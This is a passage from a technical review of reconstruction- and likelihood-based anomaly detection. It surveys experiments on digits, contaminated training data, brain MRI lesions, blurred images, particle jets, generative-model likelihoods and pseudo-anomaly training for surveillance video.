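The failures appeared in only some runs, depending on the random starting weights, the training epoch (one pass through the data), and which digits counted as normal. Bouman and Heskes tried several combinations of digits and found out-of-bounds reconstruction in only some of them. They conclude that without labelled anomalies, nobody can judge accurately whether a given network will fail on future data.

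### Inputs that someone had to search for

The network's own decoder generated these images, so the search shows that well-reproduced non-digits exist, but not how often a detector in use would receive one. This limitation matters less for intrusion detection, because an attacker with a copy of the model could run the same search. It matters more for a motor or a medical scanner, where nobody is designing the fault to escape detection.

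Bouman and Heskes recommend running such a search before using a detector. A grid with 100 steps per axis has 10,000 points for a code of two numbers, but $10^{32}$ for a code of 16. For longer codes they suggest gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a code to lower the error. The search would also have to stay away from the training codes, or it would mostly return ordinary digits. Even then, finding nothing would not prove that the network is safe.

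### Real digits as anomalies

Yamaç and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits and real images of the other seven digits as anomalies. Widening the original network's code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893 and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0.693 to 0.780. These increases fit their account of codes that are too narrow.

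They also tried other sets of normal digits with the wider code, averaging each result over five random starts. The AUROC was 0.910 when 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8 were normal, 0.829 for 2, 3, 6 and 9, and 0.704 for 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The standard deviation between random starts was at most 0.016. The choice of digits therefore affected the average AUROC much more than the starting weights did, although the starting weights may still determine whether a particular low-error spot exists.

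The table shows where the misses come from, broken down by digit and averaged over 12 runs. For this analysis, Yamaç and colleagues used a two-stage model in which a second autoencoder learns to reproduce the codes of the first. They measured how much the final copy differed from the input image and how much the second stage changed the code. They chose thresholds so that the two measures together flagged about 5% of normal images.

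| Anomalous digit | Flagged by image error | Flagged by change in code | Flagged by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 32.5% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 12.3% | 57.6% | 39.6% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 44.4% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| 6 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 36.4% |
| 8 | 87.6% | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| 9 | 10.1% | 4.9% | 87.0% |

Yamaç and colleagues attribute the contrast between 1 and 8 to join blindness. A 1 is little more than a stroke like those in 4s and 7s, so a network that can draw those digits can draw something close to a 1. The first stage therefore preserves the 1, and the image error stays small. But the code is not typical of any normal digit, so the second stage changes it, often turning the 1 into something like a 7. An 8 has closed loops that the network never learned to draw. The first encoder discards them and gives the 8 a code close to that of a 5. The copy then differs from the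 input in many pixels, but the second stage leaves the code almost unchanged because it is typical of a normal digit.

The measurements fit this explanation, but the image error may also be low simply because a 1 has little ink, so even a poor copy differs from it in few pixels. Both explanations could be true, since the altered codes show that the first stage processed 1s differently from normal digits.

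The 9s are harder to explain this way, because both measures miss them. The most likely reason is that many 9s are very close to the normal digits themselves, since a handwritten 9 can look almost the same as a 4 with a closed top.

The image error missed about nine in ten of these 1s and 9s, which are ordinary images from a public collection that nobody had to search for. This largely answers the objection for the digit network. It does not give a failure rate for other uses, because 1s and 9s are anomalies here only because the experimenters left them out of training. The average also hides the problem. With each digit counted equally, image error flagged 63% of anomalies, but the rates for 2s and 9s were not close to 63%.

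### Anomalies in the training data

The training data in all these experiments contained no anomalies. By contrast, Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on images of which 95% were 0s, the normal digit, and 5% were 2s, the anomalies. The code had 32 numbers, enough to represent both digits. After 100 or 1,000 epochs, the network reproduced 0s better than 2s, but its copies of the 0s were still inaccurate. The errors leveled off only after more than 4,000 epochs, and by then the network reproduced both digits about equally well.

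Beggel and colleagues suggest that the size of the training updates explains this. Early on, the 0s dominate the updates because there are so many of them. Once their errors are small, they contribute little, and the 2s, which have larger errors, start to determine the direction of training. With squared error, an image's contribution is proportional to the difference between the image and its copy. There are 19 normal images for each anomaly, so if all the images in a group push the weights in the same direction, the anomalies dominate once their differences are more than 19 times as large. They dominate sooner if the updates from the normal images partly cancel out.

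Merrill and Eskandarian (2020), in *Modified Autoencoder Training and Scoring for Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, also found that an autoencoder with enough capacity and training time reliably reconstructs the anomalies in its training data. One of their remedies adds up each example's errors over all of training, so that the early difference still counts at the end. Another keeps likely anomalies from affecting the weights, and a third stops training early. But as Beggel and colleagues point out, a network stopped before it has learned the normal data well will raise false alarms.

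Their test results are weaker evidence about contamination than the training errors are. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of anomalies flagged and the share of normal images accepted. Chance is 0.5. On new digits, the plain autoencoder scored 0.69 when 1% of the training images were anomalies and 0.68 when only 0.1% were. It scored the same on digits that had never been in the training data. If contamination were the main cause of these low scores, reducing it tenfold should have raised them, and the detector should have done better on the unseen digits.

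Overtraining is a likelier cause. The detector's threshold was the 90th percentile of the training errors, so it accepted 90% of the training images, but the share of new normal images it accepted fell towards zero as training went on. This would happen if the network had memorised its training images, because any new image would then have a higher error than they do. Training the same network for equally long on 0s alone would show how much the 2s had contributed to the drop.

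Beggel and colleagues' own remedy repeatedly removes training images with outlying codes, then retrains the model to reproduce the likely anomalies badly. With 1% contamination, it raised balanced accuracy on the contaminating digit to 0.94. Most of the gain came from the type of model, an adversarial autoencoder, which reached 0.91 without any cleaning. This model is trained so that its codes follow a chosen distribution, and they scored images on both the reconstruction error and the code. On clothing images, with T-shirts as normal and pullovers as anomalies, cleaning mattered more, raising the score from 0.70 to 0.81.

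### How much contamination is too much

In experiments on machine data, the amount of contamination an autoencoder can tolerate varies by dataset. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* (Donné, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used records from Scania trucks, where the anomalies were failures of the air pressure system. As contamination rose from 1.7% to 45.9%, the plain autoencoder got clearly worse at detecting failures. The performance of a version that repeatedly dropped the highest-scoring records and retrained declined much less. On readings from 28 server machines, contamination had a much smaller effect on average, and almost none on some machines.

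They raised the contamination by removing normal records and keeping the anomalies. At 45.9% contamination, only about 2% of the original normal truck records can have remained, so some of the decline may come from having too little normal data to learn from. The same change had little effect on isolation forest, a method that looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest. This suggests that the task was still possible with so little normal data, but that an autoencoder may need more.

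To explain the differences between servers, Donné and colleagues divided the average distance between normal records by the average distance between anomalies. A low ratio means the anomalies are widely scattered compared with the normal records. Detection performance tended to fall more on servers with lower ratios as contamination rose. The correlation was 0.40, so the ratio accounts for only about 16% of the variation.

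The direction agrees with the linear theory, in which a minority's influence depends on its share multiplied by its variance. The ratio for the trucks was about 0.12, so failures lay roughly eight times as far apart as normal records. If that is treated as a difference in standard deviation, the failures' variance is 69 times as large, and in the simple two-axis example the minority would take over at a share of about 1.4%. The same calculation gives about 22% for one server whose ratio was 0.529 and whose results hardly changed. Real data do not meet that example's assumptions, so these percentages are not usable limits, but they show how 2% contamination could be harmless in one data set and serious in another.

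An autoencoder can also remain useful when its training data is heavily contaminated with anomalies. In *Nanosecond anomaly detection with decision trees* (2023), physicists trained an autoencoder built from decision trees on simulated particle collisions, a third of which contained the Higgs bosons it was supposed to flag. At the same rate of background events, it accepted about twice as many Higgs events as a conventional selection rule based on pairs of photons.

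Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, tested whether cleaning the data first improves detection. They trained an autoencoder for only ten epochs, tracked how the similarity between each record and its copy changed from one epoch to the next, and removed records whose similarity changed unusually. They used ten data sets and averaged the results over several levels of contamination. Cleaning raised the autoencoder's F1 from 0.60 to 0.70 on one collection of network traffic, but made little difference on four other data sets and none on the remaining five. The autoencoder's average gain was 0.02, compared with 0.27 for local outlier factor, which compares how densely packed a record's surroundings are with those of its neighbours. The F1 scores are more informative than the significance tests, since some of the reported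 p-values exceed 1, which is impossible.

The cleaning method had trouble telling anomalies from normal records when contamination exceeded about 23%. It also removes some records from data with no anomalies, possibly including rare but legitimate states, although it kept at least 90% of the normal records.

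## Experiments with blur, small defects and simpler inputs

A digit left out of training differs from the normal digits in its overall shape, but many faults change an input much less. A scratch or a small lesion alters a few pixels, and a badly focused lens removes fine detail without adding anything unfamiliar. Reconstruction error tends to miss small defects because it averages over the whole input. It also tends to miss blur, because the error depends on how hard an input is to compress as well as how unfamiliar it is, and blurred inputs are easier to compress.

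### How averaging hides a small defect

Suppose an image has 256 by 256 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and a defect covers a 10 by 10 patch. The model works as intended and replaces the defect with normal-looking surface, so the copy is off by 0.5 at each of those 100 pixels. The squared errors add up to 100 × 0.25 = 25. Dividing by all 65,536 pixels gives a mean squared error of 0.0004, the same as an invisible error of 0.02 at every pixel. If normal images have mean squared errors between 0.002 and 0.004, depending on their texture, a defect that raises the error from 0.0025 to 0.0029 goes unnoticed.

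The detector can avoid this dilution with a local score, the highest average error in any 10 by 10 window. The window on the defect has an error of at least 0.25, a hundred times the average elsewhere. But the image contains 61,009 windows, and one with a high error is enough to flag it, so the threshold has to be above the worst window in almost every normal image. That window may contain a sharp edge that the model always reproduces slightly out of place. A faint defect that differs from its surroundings by 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to the error even in its own window, so a local score may still miss it.

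### Small lesions and artefacts in brain scans

In *Enhancing Reconstruction-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Brain MRI*, Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2024) inserted uniform grey discs into brain scans, so they knew exactly which pixels were abnormal. They trained autoencoders on 14,400 slices from 720 healthy people and tested them on 1,600 slices from another 80, with and without discs. The discs had a radius of 20 to 40 pixels and covered about 2% to 8% of a slice.

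The absolute difference between input and copy did not single out the disc in either of the two models examined most closely. The model with a code of 2,048 numbers copied the disc along with the brain. After full training, the model with a code of 128 numbers removed the disc but also changed the anatomy around it, so the errors on healthy tissue were as large as the error at the disc. A wider or narrower averaging window would not fix this second failure.

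Changing the error measure helped. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images in small windows, here 7 by 7 pixels, by their brightness, contrast and structure. The contrast part uses the standard deviation of the pixels in each window, $\sigma_x$ in the input and $\sigma_{\hat{x}}$ in the copy:

$$c = \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_{\hat{x}} + C}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{\hat{x}}^2 + C}, \qquad C = 0.0009.$$

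The term $c$ equals 1 when the two standard deviations match, so the anomaly score is $1 - c$. Inside a uniform disc, the input's standard deviation $\sigma_x$ is 0. If the model fills the disc with tissue whose standard deviation is 0.1, then $c$ is 0.0009/0.0109, or about 0.08, and the score is 0.92. The score is this high even if the disc's brightness equals the tissue's mean, in which case the mean squared error there is only 0.01.

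The other successful measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), passes both images through a network trained to recognise photographs and compares the features it extracts. Huijben and colleagues averaged the contrast and LPIPS scores from both models and judged each pixel separately. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.66. Random scores would give about 0.045, the average share of the slice that a disc covers.

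This result is probably optimistic, because they chose the models and measures using the same discs. The discs were also uniform, the property the contrast measure detects best. They then tried ten more varied kinds of artefact. Local artefacts, such as thin black stripes and smaller discs, were harder to detect than those affecting the whole slice, such as noise or patient motion. The smallest discs had a radius of 3 pixels and covered about 0.04% of a slice, so even a perfect local response would barely change the slice's average score.

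Results on real lesions are similar. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) trained recent detectors on two types of healthy brain scan, about 3,000 of each, and tested them on patients with tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis or small bright spots in the white matter. They used the Dice score, which is twice the number of correctly flagged voxels (three-dimensional pixels) divided by the number flagged plus the number in the lesion. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Average scores ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65, depending on the method and the kind of lesion, and the detectors missed small and low-contrast lesions more often.

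When the stroke scans were divided into quarters by the amount of damaged tissue, every method had lower Dice scores on scans with less damage. Part of this decline comes from how the Dice score is calculated. If a detector finds every lesion voxel and wrongly flags 100 others, its score is 2,000/2,100, or 0.95, for a lesion of 1,000 voxels, but 100/200, or 0.5, for a lesion of 50 voxels. The scores therefore make the detectors look worse at finding small lesions than they are, although the false alarms are also a problem for a doctor reading the scan.

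None of these detectors was a plain autoencoder scored by squared error. The best one, Disyre, trains on artificially altered healthy scans. So small lesions are still a problem for much newer methods. Training on more healthy scans is unlikely to solve this, because most of the detectors kept nearly the same Dice score on the validation scans when Frotscher and colleagues trained them on only 92 scans.

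### What each error measure picks up

Pixel-by-pixel error depends heavily on brightness. If healthy tissue has a brightness of 0.5 and the model perfectly reconstructs healthy tissue in place of a lesion, a lesion of brightness 0.9 has a squared error of 0.16 and one of brightness 0.55 has an error of 0.0025. The first error is 64 times the second, although the faint lesion may be more dangerous. In the comparison by Frotscher and colleagues, detectors did better on lesions that appear bright in the scan.

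Some detectors compare features from a network trained on ordinary photographs instead of comparing pixels. These did worse on small lesions but were less affected by a change of scanner. One exception, a method that reconstructs such features and scores them with SSIM, had the third-best overall performance but lost accuracy on strokes scanned with unfamiliar machines. Frotscher and colleagues suspect that SSIM is the cause, because it treats the feature maps as images and so remains sensitive to differences between scanners.

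The choice of measure also affects false alarms. All the detectors flagged more healthy tissue in older people, whose brains have changed with age, and more in men than in women. A measure sensitive enough to find a subtle lesion will often also flag harmless variation of the same size.

A better measure helps only if the input and its reconstruction differ. If the model reproduces the anomaly almost exactly, as it often does with blur, all of these measures will be close to zero.

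### Blurred images that come back better than sharp ones

Yamaç and colleagues tested whether reconstruction error could separate clean photographs from degraded ones. One of their models was the image autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a system that generates pictures. It is a VAE, and its code has about 2% as many numbers as the image. They measured reconstruction quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for brightness values between 0 and 1 is

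$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{e(x)}$$

in decibels, where $e(x)$ is the mean squared error. A higher PSNR means a lower error, and each 10 decibels is a factor of ten.

For the main blur test they used 200 video frames, each in a sharp version and at five levels of motion blur. The VAE's average PSNR was 27.59 decibels on the sharp frames and 37.01 on the most blurred ones. The corresponding errors are about 0.0017 and 0.0002, so the blurred frames had nearly nine times less error. The detector was more wrong the stronger the blur became:

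| Blur level | VAE: PSNR (dB) | VAE: AUROC | Plain autoencoder: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.59 | – | – |
| 0.2 | 29.11 | 0.355 | 0.727 |
| 0.4 | 30.84 | 0.217 | 0.658 |
| 0.6 | 32.85 | 0.111 | 0.673 |
| 0.8 | 35.22 | 0.053 | 0.770 |
| 1.0 | 37.01 | 0.035 | 0.572 |

Over these five tests and two more on another set of blurred frames, the VAE's AUROC averaged 0.133.

For example, suppose that a row of pixels alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the model's code can hold only the local average. The model's copy is then 0.5 everywhere, with a mean squared error of 0.01. Blurring the row makes it 0.5 everywhere too, so the error falls to 0. This happens because the blurred row has less detail to lose, not because it is more like the training data.

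The same reasoning applies to any linear model that keeps the broad patterns of an image and discards the fine ones. Its error is the squared size of the discarded part. If blur shrinks that part to a third of its size and leaves the rest unchanged, the error falls to a ninth, which is close to the drop Yamaç and colleagues measured.

Their plain autoencoder failed differently: it could copy almost anything, because its code had 75% as many numbers as the image. Its PSNR was about 63 decibels on both the sharp and the most blurred frames, which corresponds to a typical difference of 0.0007 per pixel, well below one step on a 256-level brightness scale. Its AUROC averaged 0.504 over all 16 tests, which also covered noise, rain and underwater photographs. A version trained to keep its copies away from degraded images averaged 0.929.

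The individual AUROCs ranged from 0.162 to 1.000, although their average of 0.504 is close to chance. The autoencoder detected added noise perfectly, because random noise does not fit even into a wide code. It scored lowest in a test where the clean and blurred photographs showed different scenes. When Yamaç and colleagues compared the same blurred images with sharp versions of those scenes, the AUROC was 0.411. The clean images in the first comparison were crops from very high-resolution photographs, with more fine detail per pixel, so much of the difference came from the choice of normal images. The rain and underwater tests have the same weakness.

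The VAE's results also follow the amount of detail. Its AUROC was 0.998 for noise and averaged 0.791 for rain, both of which add fine detail, but it was far below 0.5 for blur, which removes it. Yamaç and colleagues attribute this to the variational term in the VAE's training, but the VAE also has a much narrower code, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. They also used an existing VAE without training it on their clean photographs, so blur may have been more familiar to it than to a model trained only on sharp images. Still, the paired frames show that an image with less detail can have lower error when everything else in the scene is the same.

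### Particle jets with the roles reversed

Complexity bias is the tendency of simple inputs to have low reconstruction error whether or not they are familiar. It can make a detector look good when the anomalies are more complex than the normal data. Swapping which group is treated as normal reveals the problem, as *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (Finke, Krämer and colleagues, 2021) showed with simulated particle jets.

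A jet is a narrow spray of particles from a high-energy collision. Most jets come from light quarks or gluons, and physicists call these QCD jets after the theory of the strong force. A top quark decays into three parts, each of which starts a smaller spray, so its jet usually has three clusters. Finke and colleagues turned each jet into an image of 40 by 40 pixels, in which brightness represents the particles' momentum and the pixels add up to 1. They trained an autoencoder with a code of 32 numbers on 100,000 QCD jets, and it detected top jets with an AUROC of 0.912. When they trained the same network on top jets and used QCD jets as the anomalies, the AUROC was 0.365, so the QCD jets usually had lower reconstruction errors than the top jets.

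The sum of the two AUROCs shows how much the training data mattered. If each image's score did not depend on what the detector had trained on, swapping the roles would only reverse the ranking, and the two AUROCs would add up to 1. Here they add up to 1.277. Finke and colleagues treat the excess, about 0.28, as the part that comes from learning the particular training data. The difference between the two AUROCs, about 0.55, measures the bias towards one kind of jet.

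The bias arises because most pixels in a jet image are zero and a few are very bright. With squared error, failing to reproduce a pixel of brightness 0.3 adds 0.09 to the error, while missing one of brightness 0.01 adds 0.0001. Training therefore improves the brightest pixels first. In one example that Finke and colleagues followed through training, the network's copy resembled the average jet after one epoch. After about 100 epochs the four brightest pixels were accurate, but most of the dim ones were still missing, and further training made little difference.

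Such a network is bound to reproduce simple jets better. Suppose that it copies the four brightest pixels perfectly and leaves out the rest. A jet with two pixels of brightness 0.6 and 0.4 then has no error, while a jet with ten pixels of brightness 0.1 loses six, for a total squared error of 0.06. Real QCD images have fewer non-zero pixels than top images on average. QCD images were easier to reproduce even at the same number of pixels, probably because they lack the three-cluster structure of top images.

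Finke and colleagues tried to make the network learn more of the image by brightening the dim pixels before training. They also tried a loss that blurs both the input and the copy before comparing them. Ordinary squared error penalises a misplaced bright pixel equally whether it is one place off or on the far side of the image, but with blurring the penalty is smaller if the pixel is close to the right place. Each AUROC below is an average over four networks.

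| Change to pixel brightness | Squared error: top jets as anomalies | Squared error: QCD jets as anomalies | Blurred error: top jets as anomalies | Blurred error: QCD jets as anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0.365 | 0.928 | 0.486 |
| Square root | 0.919 | 0.566 | 0.897 | 0.623 |
| Logarithmic | 0.840 | 0.662 | 0.671 | 0.653 |
| Fourth root | 0.744 | 0.686 | 0.589 | 0.676 |
| Every non-zero pixel equal | 0.404 | 0.704 | 0.368 | 0.696 |

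The square root is a clear improvement because it helps with QCD jets with little or no loss on top jets. But the last row shows the opposite bias. When all non-zero pixels are equal and must add up to 1, an image with $N$ of them has pixels of brightness $1/N$, and their squares add up to $N \times 1/N^2 = 1/N$. An all-zero reconstruction would therefore have a squared error of 0.05 for an image with 20 non-zero pixels, but only 0.02 for one with 50. The sparser image now tends to have the higher error, whatever the network has learned.

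Finke and colleagues acknowledge that their better results on QCD jets come mostly from this reversal. With squared error, none of the networks detected QCD jets better than a rule that counts non-zero pixels. They recommend swapping the normal data and the anomalies as a minimum test of any such detector, though passing it would not show that the detector works on a third kind of jet.

The bias helps a physicist who expects new particles to produce more complex jets than ordinary ones, but the same detector would miss new particles whose jets are simpler.

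### Generative models that find unfamiliar images more likely

An alternative is to score an input by its likelihood. A generative model learns a probability distribution from its training data, and many of these models can calculate the probability density at a new input, which is that input's likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found the same failure with likelihood scores in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

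They reported the likelihood from Glow, one of the models, in bits per dimension, the average number of bits that an ideal code based on the model would need for each colour value. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New images from CIFAR-10, the dataset the model had trained on, needed 3.464 bits, and the house numbers needed only 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so a typical house number needed about 3,300 fewer bits in total than a typical CIFAR-10 image. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. A VAE and a third type of model, PixelCNN, also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. The effect did not occur when models were trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

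For a VAE, this score is closely related to reconstruction error. If the decoder models each pixel as a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation $s$, and $\beta = 2s^2/n$, then the VAE's training loss is, up to a constant, a rescaled upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. Adding the divergence term to the reconstruction error does not by itself remove the preference for simple images.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by variance. The colour values of the two collections have similar averages, but those of the house numbers vary less, by 11% to 21% depending on the colour channel. Consider a model that describes a single value by a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that this describes the training data perfectly. The average log-likelihood of new values with mean 0 and variance $v$ is

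$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) - \tfrac{v}{2},$$

which rises as $v$ falls. Values with variance 0.8 score 0.1 higher on average than the training data, and over 3,072 independent values the difference adds up to about 307. Nalisnick and colleagues derive a similar formula for a restricted version of Glow. It rests on a rough approximation, but it correctly predicted that making images greyer would raise their likelihood.

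The model in this example has no errors, so more training would not help. In high dimensions, the single most likely point can be unlike anything the distribution produces. Here the density is highest when all 3,072 values are zero, but the squares of the values in a sample add up to about 3,072, and almost never to anything near zero. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the gap for Glow persisted throughout training and barely changed when they averaged five separately trained models.

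### Separating fine detail from content

Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) offer a more specific explanation for images in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*. Edges and small patches of texture look much the same in most image collections, and they account for most of the likelihood. A model that has learned them from one collection can therefore assign high likelihood to images from another, even if it has never seen the objects in them.

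Havtorn and colleagues' evidence comes from VAEs with several levels of code, in which the lowest level holds fine detail and the highest holds more of the overall content. They trained one on images of clothing (FashionMNIST) and another on handwritten digits. The features in the two networks' early layers were strongly correlated, and the correlation fell in later layers. The clothing model also reproduced digits about as well as clothing. But when they kept only the upper codes of a digit and filled in the lower ones using what the model had learned from clothing, the copies looked more like clothes.

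They turned this into a score. Let $L$ be the usual lower bound on the log-likelihood, and let $L^{>k}$ be the bound when the model fills in the lowest $k$ levels itself. The score is

$$\text{LLR}^{>k} = L - L^{>k}.$$

For a familiar image, the upper codes predict the detail well, so replacing the lower codes reduces the bound relatively little. For a digit, the model fills in the detail of clothing, and the bound falls much further. Both bounds include the log-likelihood of the image, so subtracting one from the other removes that term and its direct bias toward simple images.

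With the clothing model, the AUROC for detecting digits rose from 0.268 for the ordinary bound to 0.984. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the best version detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.891. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Havtorn and colleagues report the value of $k$ that worked best on each set of anomalies, and an engineer without labelled anomalies could not choose $k$ this way. They also expect the score to fail when an anomaly differs from normal data only in its low-level statistics. Blur and sensor noise are differences of this kind, so the score may not detect images from an unfocused camera, even though it detects house numbers.

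Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity directly by comparing the model's likelihood with the size of the image after ordinary lossless compression. For example, suppose a standard compressor needs 5.5 bits per colour value for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 3.5 for a house number. Glow needs 3.464 bits for the photograph, about 2.0 fewer than the compressor, and 2.389 for the house number, only 1.1 fewer. The familiar photograph then gets the better score, even though Glow needs more bits for it than for the house number.

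How well such a correction works depends on the model. In the results Havtorn and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the compression method reached an AUROC of 0.950 with Glow but 0.833 with their own multi-level VAE. Ren and colleagues use a related method that subtracts the likelihood under a second model, trained on deliberately corrupted images to capture the background. Their method reached 0.930 with PixelCNN but only 0.265 with a VAE. Xiao and colleagues instead refit the encoder to each new image and measure how much the likelihood improves. Their method reached 0.875 with a VAE, but the extra optimisation makes it slow.

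*Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs* (2025) keeps the multi-level approach and examines how to divide the code dimensions among the levels for out-of-distribution detection. The division matters because Havtorn and colleagues' score works only if the upper codes hold enough of the content to predict normal detail, but not enough of the detail to reproduce an anomaly.

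## Experiments that train on pseudo-anomalies

Ordinary training never penalises a model for reproducing an unfamiliar input well. Training on real anomalies could add this penalty, but engineers often have none. They can instead make pseudo-anomalies by altering normal data, for example by pasting a strange object into a video of a street. Because they have both the normal and the altered version, they can train the model to turn the altered version back into the normal one. This is harder with a real lesion in a medical scan, because nobody knows exactly what the healthy tissue would have looked like.

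### Three training objectives

Let $x$ be a normal input, $\tilde{x}$ its altered version and $f(\tilde{x})$ the model's copy of the altered version. The simplest objective trains the model to rebuild the original:

$$L_{\text{rebuild}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\|f(\tilde{x}) - x\|^2.$$

In the plant whose two pumps never run together, suppose $x$ is (5, 0) and its altered version $\tilde{x}$ is (5, 3). Given $\tilde{x}$, a model that copies its input returns (5, 3) and has a loss of 4.5. A model that returns (5, 0) has a loss of 0, and the reconstruction error of (5, 3) is then 4.5. A model trained this way is a denoising autoencoder when the alteration is random noise.

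Another objective maximises the error on the altered input by minimising its negative:

$$L_{\text{max}} = -\frac{1}{n}\,\|f(\tilde{x}) - \tilde{x}\|^2.$$

This loss does not specify what the model should return. The output (5, 0) has a loss of −4.5, but (5, −10), which is useless as a reconstruction, has a lower loss of −84.5. The loss has no lower limit unless the network's outputs are bounded, as pixel values are.

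Yamaç and colleagues combine the two ideas in what they call push-pull training. With $d$ a distance such as the Euclidean one, and $\delta = d(\tilde{x}, x)$ the size of the alteration, their loss is

$$L_{\text{pp}} = d\big(f(\tilde{x}), x\big) + \max\big(0,\ \alpha\delta - d(f(\tilde{x}), \tilde{x})\big).$$

The first term pulls the output towards the original. The second pushes it away from the altered input until the distance between them reaches $\alpha\delta$. In the pump example $\delta$ is 3. With $\alpha = 1$, copying the input gives a loss of 3 + 3 = 6, removing half the alteration gives 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, and returning (5, 0) gives 0. The second term doubles the loss for leaving part of the alteration in place but does not change the best output. With $\alpha = 2$, returning (5, 0) and overshooting to (5, −1) both give a loss of 3, so the original is no longer the only best output.

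All three methods also train on unaltered normal inputs with an ordinary reconstruction loss, which keeps the copies of normal data accurate.

The objectives differ most when an alteration produces nothing abnormal. Speeding up a video of an empty street, for example, gives another video of an empty street. Maximising the error then trains the model to reconstruct a normal input badly. Training it to rebuild the original does no harm, because the original and the altered version are the same, and neither does push-pull training, because $\delta$ is zero and there is no push.

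### Pasted patches and skipped frames in surveillance video

Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Not to Reconstruct Anomalies*, tested the rebuilding objective on three public surveillance video datasets whose training videos show only normal scenes. Ped2 has 16 training and 12 test videos, mostly of pedestrians, and its anomalies include bikes, carts and skateboards. Avenue has 16 training and 21 test videos, with anomalies such as running, throwing things or walking in an unusual direction. ShanghaiTech has 330 training and 107 test videos from 13 locations, and its 130 anomalous events include cycling and fighting.

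Their autoencoder takes 16 consecutive greyscale frames and reproduces them. They altered about one training input in five, and trained a separate model for each of two kinds of alteration. For the first, they pasted in a patch from an unrelated collection of small photographs, between 10 pixels and half the frame on each side. They blurred its edges so that a sharp border would not give it away, and moved it slightly from frame to frame. For the second, they took every second, third, fourth or fifth frame of a normal video, which made everything in it move too fast. A pedestrian who normally moves 2 pixels per frame moves 6 if only every third frame is kept. The target output was the 16 consecutive frames starting at the same moment, in which the pedestrian walks at normal speed.

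Astrid, Zaheer and Lee (2021), in *Synthetic Temporal Anomaly Guided End-to-End Video Anomaly Detection*, used the same skipped frames but maximised the error on them. They altered only about one input in a hundred. The AUROCs from both papers are:

| Training | Ped2 | Avenue | ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data only | 0.925 | 0.815 | 0.713 |
| Patches, rebuild the original | 0.948 | 0.849 | 0.725 |
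| Skipped frames, rebuild the original | 0.965 | 0.847 | 0.760 |
| Skipped frames, maximise the error | 0.984 | 0.871 | 0.737 |

Every version beat the model trained on normal data alone. With skipped frames, maximising the error worked better on Ped2 and Avenue, and rebuilding the original worked better on ShanghaiTech. The share of altered inputs also differed, so the table does not isolate the effect of the objective.

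The models' reconstructions of real anomalies suggest that the training objective worked as intended. When someone in an Avenue video tossed a backpack into the air, the model trained on patches left it out and filled in the background. The model trained on skipped frames drew cyclists in the wrong place, as if they were moving at walking pace. Patches cut from Ped2's own training videos also helped on Ped2, so the patches did not have to contain foreign objects. Astrid and colleagues attribute this benefit to the odd shapes left after cropping a pedestrian.

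These AUROCs are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work with a fixed threshold on a live camera. Both papers rescale the scores within each test video, so that the worst-reproduced frame gets 1 and the best-reproduced gets 0. This suits the test, because every test video contains an anomaly, but on a live camera the worst-reproduced frame would get a 1 even on a day without anomalies.

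By 2024, other kinds of detector were scoring much higher on these collections. *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies* (Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues, 2024) compares published results, in which a method by Georgescu and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.998 on Ped2, 0.928 on Avenue and 0.902 on ShanghaiTech. That method also trains on skipped and reordered frames, but it first uses an object detector to find the people and things in each scene. Methods that rely on object detection struggle with events that involve no recognisable object, such as an unattended fire.

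### Noise from a second network

Skipped frames help only if anomalies move unusually, and they have no equivalent in single images. To avoid such assumptions, Astrid and colleagues trained a second network $G$ to make the alteration. It receives a normal input and produces noise, which they add to the input to get $\tilde{x} = x + G(x)$. They train $G$ to minimise

$$L_G = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\|f(\tilde{x}) - \tilde{x}\|^2 - \lambda\,\|\tilde{x} - x\|^2\Big).$$

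This loss is low when the noise is large and the autoencoder still copies the altered input well. Training alternates between the two networks, and the autoencoder learns to rebuild the original from whatever $G$ currently produces.

The thermometer model reproduces (100, 100) perfectly, so adding the noise (95, 95) to the normal reading (5, 5) gives $G$ a very low loss. The autoencoder then trains to return (5, 5) for (100, 100), which removes the false negative. In this example, the method finds and corrects outlier reconstruction without anyone specifying what an anomaly looks like. With images and video, Astrid and colleagues limit the altered pixels to the valid brightness range.

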